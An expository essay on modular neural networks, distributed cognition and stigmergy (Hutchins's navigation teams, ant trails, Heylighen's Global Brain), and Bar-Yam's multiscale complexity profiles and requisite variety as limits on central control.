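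The same happens with words. Bar-Yam considers a small network that can hold nine three-word sentences, such as "Big Bob ran". Cut into three parts, one each for adjectives, nouns and verbs, it can hold only three sentences. If these are "Big Bob ran", "Kind John ate" and "Tall Susan fell", it recognises all 27 combinations of their words, including "Kind Susan ran", but has no record of who fell. Bar-Yam compares this to the difference between grammar and meaning. The undivided network holds particular statements but has no information about where one word ends and another begins. Dividing it makes the words interchangeable but loses the facts.

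In both examples, something has to separate the information before it reaches the parts. Bar-Yam assigns this job to another network, which for language has to parse each sentence, but he does not model that network in detail. The calculation therefore shows how useful a good division is, but not how a mind would find one. Minsky's account of the water jars doesn't explain this either.

### Weakening the links

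People can both make up new sentences and remember a particular event, such as who fell, so a realistic model needs a partly divided network. In *Substructure in Complex Systems and Partially Subdivided Neural Networks I*, Sadr-Lahijany and Bar-Yam (2002) multiply every connection between parts by a number g. At g = 1 the network is undivided, and only whole stored patterns are stable. At g = 0 the parts are separate, and every combination of their stored patterns is stable.

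In between, the value of g determines which combinations are stable. Each part pushes its own neurons towards the pattern it holds with a strength of 1, and every other part pushes them with a strength of g. Parts that hold a piece of the same stored pattern help, and in the worst case all the others push the wrong way. Suppose there are q parts, and a is the smallest number of them that hold pieces of the same stored pattern. The combination is stable if

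1 + g(a − 1) > g(q − a), which is the same as g < 1/(1 + q − 2a)

If four parts each hold a piece of a different pattern, g has to be below 1/3. If two parts hold one pattern and two hold another, any weakening of the links is enough. Both results assume that the network has stored few patterns and that its neurons make no random errors. Sadr-Lahijany and Bar-Yam also calculated what happens when neurons sometimes switch at random. Whole patterns tolerated the most noise and faded gradually as the noise increased, while combinations collapsed suddenly.

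Their paper is mainly mathematical analysis, but Bar-Yam's chapter includes simulations of networks with 100 neurons in four parts. These show the effect of weaker links when the memory is nearly full:

| Strength of links between the four parts | Whole patterns recalled | New combinations recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (undivided) | about 11 | none |
| 0.2 | 6 to 7 | about 70 |
| 0 (separate) | just over 3 | nearly 400 |

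With links at a fifth of their full strength, the network keeps more than half of its whole patterns and still recognises many new combinations. This is a workable compromise, at least for this small network.

The compromise only works with a few parts. If seven other parts push on a neuron at random, the chance that they all push the same way is 1 in 2⁷, or just under 1%, which is about the error rate the network can tolerate. With more parts, only their average effect matters, and the network behaves either like one undivided network or like many separate ones. Bar-Yam puts the limit at about seven parts and infers that a larger system needs parts within parts, as a brain has hemispheres, lobes and smaller regions. He also connects the limit with the finding that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. The match is suggestive, but the number comes from this model's error tolerance,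 and a different learning rule could change it.

The strength of the links also affects whether the network is one thing or several. If there are no links, removing a part has no effect on the others, as with the two chess computers in a crate. Bar-Yam points out that removing a tenth of a fully connected network also has little effect on the rest, because no neuron depends much on any small group of others. The behaviour of the whole depends on every part only when the links are of intermediate strength.

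Links between parts can also make them behave differently. In *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* (2026), links between several Hopfield networks penalise them for settling on the same pattern, which encourages each network to specialise in a different memory.

A network with weak links between its parts is harder to train, because the small parts overload before the whole does. Bar-Yam's *Neural Networks II* suggests disconnecting the parts from time to time, so that each can strengthen some of its patterns and lose the rest. *Sleep as temporary brain dissociation* (Bar-Yam, 1993) proposes that this happens during sleep, with the smallest groups of neurons separating in the deepest stages. People would then remember recent events whole, while older memories gradually broke up into reusable pieces. The paper's simulations show that such relearning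 can strengthen some memories at the expense of others, but not that it happens in sleeping brains, which Bar-Yam left for brain imaging to test.

### Brains and trained networks

Bar-Yam calls these models drastic simplifications. Real synapses work in one direction, for example, while the models' connections are equally strong in both. Real brains have specialised parts at several scales, but there are other possible reasons for this. According to *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024), modules can make a brain more robust to injury, and brains have to work with limited space, material and energy. Bar-Yam argues that limited space explains why a brain can't connect every neuron to every other, but not why different regions do different jobs.

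Brain scans give mixed evidence on whether stronger division helps. *Longitudinal changes in functional connectivity networks in the first year following stroke* cites a study of healthy adults in which more modular brain activity went with better performance on simpler tasks and less modular activity with better performance on complex ones. In *Multiscale network reorganization during the multidimensional recollection of naturalistic events*, people who recalled events better had more integrated and less modular brain networks. This fits the model, in which remembering a particular event depends on the links between parts. Both findings are correlations, and they concern which regions are active together, not how strong the connections are.

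*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that on tasks made of separate subtasks, the number of training examples an undivided network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while the number a modular network needs does not. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes an experiment on a network with a separate channel for each of two inputs. Each channel learned a quadratic function of its own input, and the network gave good answers for combinations of inputs far outside its training data. Undivided networks did much worse. As with the initials, these advantages depend on the task being made of separate parts.

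A network can also develop separate parts during training. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, studied networks whose neurons, like real ones, use energy when active and can't have negative activity. A neuron that represents two variables needs a baseline high enough to keep its activity from going negative even when both are at their lowest. If each variable alone needs a baseline of 1, two separate neurons use 1² + 1² = 2 units of energy, and a shared neuron uses 2² = 4. If the two variables are never at their lowest together, the shared neuron may need a baseline of only 1 and so use 1 unit, less than two separate neurons.

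Dorrell and colleagues tested this with pictures in which a single pixel was lit. The network had to identify which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. When every combination occurred equally often, each neuron encoded either the region or the position. When the researchers removed combinations of extreme values, neurons began to encode both. Other, more drastic changes to the data had less effect. This result suggests that a weaker condition than the independence of information, which Bar-Yam uses to justify separate parts, can be enough. Colour and motion could be strongly correlated and still be encoded by separate neurons, as long as their extreme values sometimes occur together.

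Giving a network separate modules does not ensure that they do different things. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that modules in small artificial networks specialised only when the features of their environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when resources were scarce. Specialisation also changed over time, depending on when information passed between the modules and how much, so the same network can look more divided at one moment than at another even though its connections have not changed. Specialisation can also be partial. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), networks that learned several tasks under pressure to use few components developed compact parts for particular tasks, alongside parts that several tasks shared.

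## Heylighen on collective intelligence and distributed cognition

Minsky's agents and Bar-Yam's neurons belong to one brain, and their connections develop together. Heylighen wants to explain how separate people, who have no such connections, can still think together. He builds on research into distributed cognition, in which people and tools share the work of remembering, reasoning or deciding. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied an especially clear case on the bridges of US Navy ships.

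### A position every three minutes

In open water, one sailor can track a ship's position. Near a port, the calculations have to be done too quickly for one person, so a team takes over. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats such a team as a single system that computes. His main example is the team on a helicopter carrier he calls the *Palau*.

Charles Bazerman, reviewing the book in *Review Symposium* (1996), describes the routine, which up to ten people repeat about every three minutes. Two sailors stand on opposite sides of the ship, each with a telescopic sight and a compass scale. On a signal over the intercom, they find three agreed landmarks, then read and report the bearing of each (its direction in degrees). A recorder on the bridge logs the bearings and repeats them aloud. A plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw each bearing as a line on the chart, and the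 ship is where the lines cross. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, while the navigator and an assistant supervise and interpret the results.

Nobody follows the whole process as it happens. The sailor at the sight only has to find a landmark and read out three digits, without needing to think of them as a direction, and the plotter can work from those numbers without seeing the landmark.

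Two lines are enough to fix a ship's position, so the third is a check. The three lines normally form a small triangle, which gets bigger if one bearing is wrong. The mistake is hard to see in any single bearing. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly many mistakes aboard several ships, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them. Sailors begin with the simplest job, reading bearings, and later move on to recording and plotting, so whoever receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it, which helps them catch the mistake.

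Hutchins concludes that a group's abilities depend on its organisation and can't be predicted from its members' abilities alone. He simulated communities of small neural networks that exchanged information, and found that more communication sometimes made the community perform worse.

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a ship that lost an important piece of navigation equipment while entering a harbour. After some chaotic attempts, the team settled into a new routine as good as one a designer might have planned. Some of it came from deliberate thought, but the new division of labour came from individuals each adjusting to the task in front of them. Hutchins argues that the team was using this division of labour before any member had worked it out. He infers this from what the sailors said and did, so someone may have understood it without mentioning it.

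### Mental maps

In *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web* (1999), Heylighen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems. A group has collective intelligence if it finds more or better solutions than all its members would find working separately. Two chess computers in a crate don't meet this definition, and Heylighen thinks many committees barely do.

Heylighen defines a problem as a difference between the situation someone perceives and the situation they want. Solving it means finding a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Trying the actions in the mind first is usually quicker, but it requires a mental map. The map consists of possible states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a preference for each action, which is a number between 0 and 1. Mathematically, the map is a network whose links have directions and weights.

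Suppose a visitor is looking for the station in an unfamiliar town. The states are street corners, and the actions are walks along a street to the next corner. At the first corner, the visitor gives the main road a preference of 0.7, a side street 0.2 and an alley 0.1. The simplest search method is to take the untried street with the highest preference at each corner and go back to an earlier corner after a dead end. An engineer investigating why a footbridge sways can search in the same way, with tests instead of streets. Adding streets to the map makes new routes possible but also creates more wrong turns, so the preferences have to improve as well.

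Combining several people's mental maps is difficult. If all the maps are the same, everyone finds the same solutions, and cooperation only saves time. If the maps differ, people can fill each other's gaps, but a solution makes sense only to someone who has the relevant part of the map. People would therefore have to explain their maps to each other, and nobody can remember dozens of other people's maps. Heylighen adds that only one person can speak at a time in a meeting, that people compete for status, and that experts use the same words differently. Splitting into smaller groups lets more people talk, but each group then has to keep up with what the others are doing.

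Heylighen's solution is a *collective mental map*, a shared memory outside everyone's head that all members can read and change. The chart on the *Palau* is close to one, although only the plotter draws on it. His main example is ants.

### Termite mounds and ant trails

The French entomologist Pierre Grassé introduced the term "stigmergy" in 1959 for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. He studied termites, which at first drop mud more or less at random. Heaps of mud attract other termites, which add to them, and bigger heaps attract more termites. The largest heaps grow into columns, which lean towards each other until they meet and form arches. The termites don't have to communicate directly or remember what they have done.

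Ants use traces that carry information but are not part of the finished work. An ant that returns to the nest with food leaves a trail of scent, and other ants are more likely to follow a stronger scent. If those ants also find food, they add scent on the way back. Scent evaporates, so a trail that no ants reinforce disappears.

Ants can find the shorter of two trails by this process. Suppose 100 ants can reach the same food by trail A or trail B. A round trip takes six minutes on A and four on B, so in each twelve-minute period an ant makes two trips on A or three on B. Each trip adds one unit of scent, and half of the old scent evaporates each period. The ants split evenly in the first period, and afterwards in proportion to the scent on each trail.

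| Twelve-minute round | Ants on A | Ants on B | Scent added to A | Scent added to B | Total scent on A | Total scent on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 180 | 130 | 255 |
| 3 | 34 | 66 | 68 | 199 | 133 | 326 |
| 10 | 11 | 89 | 22 | 267 | 54 | 519 |

The numbers are rounded. After ten rounds, about nine in ten ants choose the shorter trail, although no ant has measured or compared the trails. If the food then ran out, the ants would come back with nothing and add no scent, and the 519 units on B would fall below 1 in another ten rounds.

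Reinforcement can also be too strong. If every ant always chose the strongest scent, they would all crowd onto one trail and be slow to find new food once the old source ran out. Heylighen cites a computer search method by Marco Dorigo and colleagues (1996) that imitates ants and worked best when the chance of choosing a path was proportional to the strength of its trail, as in the table.

The trails are a map in Heylighen's sense because each patch of scent marks a place, a possible next step and how promising that step is. They are selective, since most of the ants' wandering leaves no lasting trace. A complete record of a discussion isn't selective, so Heylighen doesn't count it as a collective mental map. The longer people talk, the longer the record becomes and the harder it is to work out what to do from it.

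Heylighen borrows two examples of human stigmergy from the philosopher Pierre Lévy. Football players rarely need to shout instructions because they all react to the ball, and producers who have never met respond to the same price by making more or less of something. Wikipedia is closer to the termite mound. A gap in an article prompts one reader to add a paragraph, and a mistake in that paragraph prompts another to correct it, without any contact between them. But text doesn't evaporate as pheromones do, so an outdated sentence stays until someone removes it. Unlike termites, Wikipedia's editors also have discussion pages for cases where they disagree.

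Heylighen describes three ways to build a collective map from individual contributions, one of which is to average everyone's preferences. He cites a simulation by Norman Johnson in which many agents learned their way through a maze. The route based on their averaged preferences was shorter than a typical agent's route and, with enough agents, shorter than the best agent's. But even with a hundred agents the gain was small, and every agent had to explore the maze first. The kind of feedback ants use is more efficient, because one ant's discovery is enough to start a trail.

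The third way is division of labour, in which each person knows a different part of the map. The parts have to overlap, or there will be no path from one to another. A chemist and a biologist may not understand each other but may both understand a molecular biologist. The *Palau*'s crew has a similar overlap because its senior members have done the junior jobs.

### A web of 150 nouns

Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, tested whether people's choices could organise a small part of the web the way ants organise their trails. They gave each of the 150 most frequent English nouns its own page. Each page listed ten other nouns, and visitors clicked on the one they associated most strongly with the title noun. This took them to the chosen noun's page. Visitors could also ask for more words, but few did.

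The lists were random at first. Each click then changed the strength of some links, and each page always showed its ten strongest. If a visitor went from "knowledge" to "book" and from there to "education", the program applied three rules:

- Frequency: the two links that the visitor used, from "knowledge" to "book" and from "book" to "education", each gained 1 point.
- Transitivity: the link from "knowledge" to "education" gained 0.5 points, although the visitor hadn't used it.
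- Symmetry: the two reverse links, from "book" to "knowledge" and from "education" to "book", each gained 0.3 points.

The second and third rules can put a word on a list where no visitor has yet seen it. If the word is a poor match, visitors ignore it and it drops off again.

According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, the website of a project that Heylighen helps to run, the experiment ran twice in 1995. Each run had more than 600 volunteers, and only the second used the symmetry rule. The first five words on the list for "mind" changed from "table", "order", "figure", "party" and "question" to "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view" and "education" after 4,200 clicks across the whole network. Both networks were fairly well organised after 2,500 clicks, although there were more than 22,000 possible links.

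The words also formed groups, although none of the rules refers to groups. One group contained words for time, such as "century", "day" and "evening", and another contained "building", "office", "work" and "room". The groups in the two runs overlapped by 76%, even though the runs had different volunteers and random starting lists. Bollen and Heylighen consider this encouraging but don't treat two runs as proof that the result is stable.

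Some pages improved much less than others because words with many links attracted more visitors, whose clicks strengthened those links further. In the first run, nearly all visitors ended up in the same cluster of related words, and the pages outside it stayed poorly connected. The symmetry rule reduced this problem by creating links that led out of the cluster. Heylighen argues that a larger system of this kind would preserve unusual interests, because the people visiting the relevant pages would mostly share them. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since the less popular pages improved least.

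There is also no direct evidence that the final lists matched the visitors' own associations. In *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, Bollen and Heylighen acknowledge that they had no reliable measure of these associations, so they added simulations with an artificial visitor.

The experiment also doesn't meet Heylighen's definition of collective intelligence, because Bollen and Heylighen didn't compare the network with what the volunteers could have done separately. One person could probably write a good list of words related to "mind" in a minute or two. The result shows that a useful map can form from hundreds of small choices without an editor. That supports Heylighen's account of how collective maps grow, but not his claim that they make a group more intelligent than its members.

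### Passing on a challenge

A map can help a group find a solution, but someone still has to act on it. Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, describe how a problem moves through an organisation. Hutchins had described the navigation team's work as information moving from one person or tool to the next, for example from sight to log to chart. Heylighen and Beigi add people's goals to this account. They define a challenge as a situation that prompts someone to act because acting would leave them better off than not acting. It can be an opportunity, such as a tasty treat, or a danger, such as a poisonous snake.

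When one person can't fully deal with a challenge, their action turns it into a new challenge for someone else. An architect can't build a house alone, but a finished plan gives a contractor something to do, and the contractor's work does the same for the plumber. Heylighen calls this *challenge propagation*. It ends when no further action is needed.

In his later work, Heylighen lists four forms of coordination, all of which occur on the *Palau*. *Alignment* means that people's actions serve the same goal and don't get in each other's way, as when the two sailors at the sights wait for the signal before reading their bearings. *Division of labour* means that people do different parts of the job, as the two sailors do by standing on different sides of the ship. In a *workflow*, one person's result is the next person's starting point, as when the bearings pass from the sights to the recorder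 and then to the plotter. *Aggregation* combines several results into one, as when the plotter turns three lines into one position.

Heylighen and Beigi represent each person's knowledge as rules of the form "if X, then Y". In their example, a client request goes from John to Ann, then to Barbara, then to Tom. The request might, for instance, be a complaint about a footbridge. John answers the phone, recognises that the complaint is about vibration, and passes it to Ann. Ann knows that vibration in this type of bridge usually comes from the joints, so she passes it to Barbara, who specialises in joints. Barbara recognises the signs of a loose joint and calls Tom in maintenance, who knows how to tighten it. The firm can get from the complaint to the repair even though none of the four knows all the rules involved.

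If Barbara is working in another office and Ann doesn't have the number, the firm can't help the client. Everyone still works for the firm and knows what they knew before. Heylighen and Beigi conclude that the connections between people are part of what an organisation knows.

### The Global Brain

For Heylighen, the largest network of this kind is the Global Brain, a distributed intelligence that self-organises from all the people and computers on the planet and the links between them. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, he objects that similar earlier proposals by other writers were unclear about how such a network would learn, think and solve problems.

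His own proposal is an extension of the noun experiment. The network learns when the links that people use become stronger, as synapses do in Hebb's theory. It thinks by *spreading activation*. A computer program starts with a few documents related to a question and follows their links to others, giving each document a relevance score:

R(j) = K(j) · Σ P(i, j) · R(i), summed over all documents i that link to document j

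R is relevance, K is how well a document matches the words in the question, and P is the strength of a link. If a document has a match of 0.8, and two documents with relevance 1 and 0.5 link to it with strengths 0.6 and 0.4, its relevance is 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.64. The program repeats the calculation until it finds no more documents with high scores. When Bollen and Heylighen tried spreading activation on the network of nouns, the clues "control" and "society" led to "government", and "building", "work" and "paper" led to "office".

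Web companies have since built some of these mechanisms. In 1999, Heylighen saw PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, as a first step because it uses links made by many authors, but he thought it too static because those links didn't change with use. Search engines and online shops now commonly adjust their results to what people click on. But the companies that own them choose the ranking rules for their own purposes, whereas in Heylighen's picture the order comes from the users.

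Nobody has compared the whole planet's problem solving with what its people could achieve separately, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The Global Brain is therefore more a programme for designing networks than a tested theory of an existing mind. Heylighen also uses it to argue against a standalone superintelligence. The Global Brain itself would be extremely divided, because billions of people would do most of its thinking, but it would have no other intelligence of its size to exchange anything with.

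### Do the links do any of the thinking?

Someone could accept all of this and still believe that only the people think, while the network carries their messages. In the footbridge example, each step from the complaint to the repair takes place in somebody's head. The missing phone number doesn't refute this view, because a broken phone can end a conversation without being one of the speakers. Heylighen and Beigi's argument shows that an organisation needs its links, which someone who holds this view can accept.

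A better test would keep the people and their information the same and change only who talks to whom, and when. If this affected only how quickly the group reached an answer, or whether it reached one, we could say that the links just carry messages. If it regularly changed which answer the group reached, the pattern of links would partly determine the answer. Hutchins's simulations are a small-scale version of this test, and the amount of communication did affect how well the networks performed. But they were simple artificial networks, and the same result in groups of people would be stronger evidence.

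It also matters whether any member could have done all the thinking. An experienced navigator can do the whole calculation alone in open water, and the team mainly adds speed and catches mistakes, so the *Palau*'s team is a weaker case than it first seems. The ants are a stronger case because the comparison between the two trails takes place in the scent on the ground rather than in any ant, although few people would call it thinking.

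The objection also applies to neurons. No neuron in a Hopfield network recognises a pattern, and the connections only pass signals, but the strengths of those connections determine what the network recalls. So anyone who accepts that brains think can't rule out that a group thinks merely because its links carry signals. The objector could reply that people already have minds and neurons don't, so there is no need to add another mind for the group. This may be right, but testing what groups can solve won't settle it, because it is a claim about who has a mind.

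Heylighen and Beigi avoid this difficulty by attributing simple mental properties to almost everything. They treat a ball that rolls downhill as if it wanted to reach the bottom, because it tends to end up there despite the stones and gullies that push it off course. On this view, an organisation clearly has a mind, but so does a thermostat, and we therefore learn little about organisations by concluding that they have one. The more modest claim is that some of a group's problem solving depends on how its members are connected, and it doesn't require attributing minds to simple objects.

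Navy navigation teams offer some support for the modest claim. Seifert and Hutchins point out that these teams keep doing their job even though members often leave and new ones arrive. Like the engineer who changes employers, the team keeps its skill when its circumstances change, which is one reason to treat it as separately bounded. But the new sailors learn the work from those who stay. If the navy replaced the whole crew at once with people who had never navigated, the team would lose most of its skill, even with the same charts, instruments and written procedures.

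## Bar-Yam's complexity profile and the limits of central control

Bar-Yam argues that one person can't direct a group whose joint behaviour is more complex than that person, and that modern society has already passed this limit. A captain can turn a whole ship with one order, but couldn't also read every bearing, run the engines and cook the meals. The argument needs a measure of complexity, and the most obvious one gives an odd result.

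### A person and a gas

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, define the complexity of a system's behaviour as the length of its description, which depends on how many different things the system could be doing. A light bulb that is either on or off takes 1 bit to describe, and a system with eight equally likely states takes 3 bits. Complexity in this sense is the same quantity as entropy.

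They then compare a person with a gas that contains exactly the same molecules. The gas molecules can be almost anywhere, while the person's have to form bones, blood and nerves. The gas therefore has far more possible arrangements, so listing the positions of all its molecules takes more information, and by that measure it is more complex than the person. Order is a poor measure of complexity too. A cannonball in flight is extremely orderly because its atoms all move together, but its position and velocity are nearly enough to describe it.

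Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam conclude that complexity can't be a single number, because the length of a description depends on how much detail it includes. Someone watching from across a room can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, but a description of a person has to include gestures, facial expressions and speech. In *Multiscale Complexity / Entropy*, Bar-Yam writes that a human body that reached equilibrium would be "a murky liquid". That liquid would take the most information to describe atom by atom, but hardly any to describe as it looks to the naked eye.

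In his 2002 encyclopedia article *Complexity Rising*, Bar-Yam estimates that describing every atom in a person would take about 10³¹ bits. A video of the person's whole life, recorded with roughly the precision of human eyesight, would fill about a million CD-ROMs, or a few thousand trillion bits. The description of the atoms is more than a million billion times as long as the video.

A complexity profile gives the amount of information needed to describe a system at each scale, where scale means the number of parts that act together. Bar-Yam compares changing the scale to changing a camera's focus rather than its zoom, because a blurred picture still shows the whole system in less detail. The profile of a gas starts very high and drops almost to nothing, because the movements of its independent molecules cancel out. The cannonball's profile is low but stays the same up to the largest scale.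 A person's profile falls gradually, because there is something new to describe at the scale of limbs, fingers, organs, cells and molecules.

### Ashby's law

In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, which connects complexity to what a system can cope with. The law states that a system needs at least as many distinct responses as there are situations that call for different ones. If 100 situations each need a different response and the system has only 10 responses, it can deal properly with at most 10 of the situations.

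The law also has a form that uses entropy. Let X be the state of the system and Y the situation it faces, with two situations counting as one if the same response will do for both. A system that always responds differently to different situations gives the situation away, because anyone who sees the response can infer what caused it. No uncertainty about Y remains after seeing X:

H(Y|X) = 0

The uncertainty about X and Y together is H(X) + H(Y|X), which is now just H(X). The uncertainty about both can't be less than the uncertainty about Y alone, so

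H(X) ≥ H(Y)

Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety". In the Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn object that the slogan is too strong, because some disturbances disappear without any response. They write the law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the responses, K is the amount that passive buffering absorbs, and V(E) is the variety that still gets through. If a house faces 16 equally likely kinds of weather (4 bits), its heating has four settings (2 bits), and its thick walls absorb 1 bit, the indoor temperature still varies by at least 1 bit. Heylighen and Joslyn also mention a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in a fairly complicated environment, though it can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements.

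The bacterium need not break the law if Y includes only differences that call for different responses. If it only has to speed up or slow down, Y has two states. The same point applies to a stronger version of the law in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), which says that a controller has to be at least as complex as the system it controls. This can't be right if complexity is a single number, since a thermostat with two states controls a room that contains about 10²⁷ molecules of air. The thermostat works because it only has to respond to whether the room is too cold. But this defence makes the law harder to use, because one has to know which situations need different responses before one can find out how complex an environment is. For an economy, or even a swaying footbridge, finding that out can take most of the effort.

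### Thermostats and sofas

Having enough responses overall isn't sufficient if the wrong parts have them. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, therefore compare a system with its environment part by part. For each part xᵢ of the system they define a matching part yᵢ of the environment, which contains the situations that need a different response from that particular part. The system matches its environment if

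H(yᵢ|xᵢ) = 0 for every part i

Their example is a pair of thermostats in two rooms. If the rooms get cold independently, the thermostats must be able to switch independently, and if the rooms always need heat together, the thermostats must switch together. Suppose the rooms get cold independently, but each thermostat heats its own room and measures the other room's temperature. Ashby's original condition still holds, because the pair has 2 bits of variety and anyone who sees both thermostats can work out which rooms are cold. But H(y₁|x₁), the uncertainty about whether the first room needs heat given the first thermostat's state, is 1 bit, because the two are unrelated.

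The same reasoning applies to governments. One national education policy can't fit towns with different needs. If every city sets its own rules for foreign trade or for a company that operates in all of them, the rules won't be consistent, as they need to be.

From the part-by-part condition, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove a multi-scale law of requisite variety. If a system X matches its environment Y, then

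C_X(n) ≥ C_Y(n) at every scale n

where C_X(n) is the complexity of X at scale n. Two people who can't cooperate may be able to move a great variety of small objects, but they have no complexity at the scale of a sofa that takes two people to lift. Being able to cooperate doesn't help either if it is with the wrong person. In an example from the 2019 article, two pairs of friends have to move two sofas, and each person can coordinate only with their own friend. Each pair can lift a sofa, but if someone assigns one member of each pair to each sofa, neither sofa moves.

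### Eight switches

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam calculate a complexity profile by cutting the system into pieces, one cut at a time, until every part is alone. The complexity at scale 1 is the entropy of the whole system, C(1) = H(X). Each later value is the mutual information between the two pieces that the latest cut has separated:

C(n) = I(A; B), where A and B are the pieces created by the cut that raises the number of pieces from n − 1 to n

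If n pieces all contain the same information, at least n parts must share it, so the number of pieces can stand for the scale.

Suppose a system consists of eight switches, each of which is on half the time and so has an entropy of 1 bit. If all eight are independent, the whole system has an entropy of 8 bits. The two sides of any cut share no information, so every later value in the profile is 0.

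If the switches form four pairs, and the two switches in each pair are always in the same state, the whole system has only 4 bits. The first cut can put one switch from each pair on each side. Either side then determines the other, so their mutual information is 4 bits. The switches within each side are independent, so further cuts add nothing.

If all eight switches are always in the same state, the whole system has 1 bit, and each of the seven cuts separates two pieces that share this bit.

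| Scale | Eight independent switches | Four identical pairs | Eight identical switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit at each scale |
| Sum | 8 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |

The sums are equal because of what Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call the sum rule:

C(1) + C(2) + C(3) + … = H(x₁) + H(x₂) + … + H(x_N)

Each cut splits a piece into two halves whose entropies add up to the entropy of the piece plus the mutual information between the halves. After the last cut, only single switches remain. The total therefore depends only on how much each switch can vary by itself, and connecting the switches only moves complexity from one scale to another.

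Suppose the switches are eight people, each holding a rope attached to a mast, who must all pull or let go together. This task has 1 bit of complexity at every scale up to 8. Eight people acting independently have 8 bits at scale 1 but none at scales 2 to 8, so they fail. If each person instead has to guard a different door, the task has 8 bits at scale 1, and a group that always acts in unison has only 1.

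Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a similar choice in manufacturing. Workers who all cooperate on an assembly line can make huge numbers of identical cars, while workers who work independently can make many different things but only a few of each. The trade-off is exact only for a fixed set of workers and machines, because a factory that hires more people or buys more machines can increase both variety and volume. In healthcare, they argue, a large central organisation suits vaccination, where nearly everybody gets the same thing, but not the management of individual patients' cases.

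A profile also depends on where one makes the cuts. If the first cut divides the four pairs so that two whole pairs are on each side, the sides have nothing in common, and the complexity at scale 2 is 0. Separating the partners on one side then gives 2 bits at scale 3, and doing the same on the other side gives 2 bits at scale 4. The sum is still 8, but the profile now has complexity at scale 4 although no more than two switches ever act together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam advise cutting through the strongest connections first, which gives a more sensible profile here. They also point out that the multi-scale law holds for every way of cutting, provided one cuts the system and its environment in the same way. A badly chosen profile can therefore still validly show that a system can't cope with its environment, though it may miss a problem that a better one would reveal.

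### A profile that goes below zero

Bar-Yam had used a multi-scale law for two decades before this proof. In *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, Bar-Yam (2004) applied one to the military, healthcare and education, and to the limits of central planning. His earlier complexity profile measured the information that at least k parts of a system share. For three parts, *Multiscale Complexity / Entropy* gives these formulas:

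C(1) = H(x₁, x₂, x₃)

C(2) = H(x₁, x₂) + H(x₁, x₃) + H(x₂, x₃) − 2H(x₁, x₂, x₃)

C(3) = H(x₁) + H(x₂) + H(x₃) − H(x₁, x₂) − H(x₁, x₃) − H(x₂, x₃) + H(x₁, x₂, x₃)

This profile gives the same results as the new one for the three sets of switches in the table, but not for every system. Bar-Yam's *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety* (2004) considers three switches of which an odd number must always be on. Any two can be in any state, and together they determine the third. The entropy is 1 bit for each switch, 2 bits for each pair and 2 bits for all three together. The formulas give 2 bits at scale 1, 2 bits at scale 2 and −1 bit at scale 3.

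To see how this breaks the law, suppose the first switch responds to one signal, the second responds to another, independent signal, and nothing in the environment depends on the third. The system copes perfectly with its environment, because the first two switches reveal both signals. The environment has 2 bits of complexity at scale 1 and none at larger scales. At scale 3 the system's complexity is negative, so it is lower than the environment's.

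| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, by either method | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three switches, earlier profile | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Three switches, new profile | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without the third switch, the earlier profile would be 2, 0 and 0. Adding that switch lowered the system's complexity at the largest scale, even though the other two could still do everything they did before. The new profile can't go below zero because mutual information is never negative.

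In his 2004 paper on emergence, Bar-Yam defends the negative values as the sign of a real constraint on the whole that no smaller group of parts reveals. An example is a fixed budget, where no department can spend more unless another spends less. The earlier profile may be worth keeping for finding such constraints, but it can't be used to compare a system with its environment. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam write that studies of management, military defence and governance had implicitly relied on the law at every scale, and that they know of no earlier profile that satisfies both the law and the sum rule in general.

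### Directing people through a hierarchy

*Complexity Rising* bases its argument against central control on an idealised hierarchy, in which people coordinate only through their managers. If two workers have different managers, a request from one to the other goes up to the lowest manager above both and back down. One half of the organisation can therefore respond to the other only through the words or actions of the person at the top. Bar-Yam infers that the joint behaviour of the organisation can't be more complex than that person. A hierarchy lets one person's decisions have large-scale effects, but it doesn't make those decisions more complex.

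Information theory supports this inference. Let Z be everything that the person at the top passes on to two departments, A and B, during some period. If the departments have no other connection, they are independent once Z is known, and then

I(A; B) ≤ H(Z)

For example, two departments might each have a thousand people who make one yes-or-no decision an hour. If the director can pass on only 10 bits an hour, an observer who sees all thousand decisions in one department learns at most 10 bits about those in the other.

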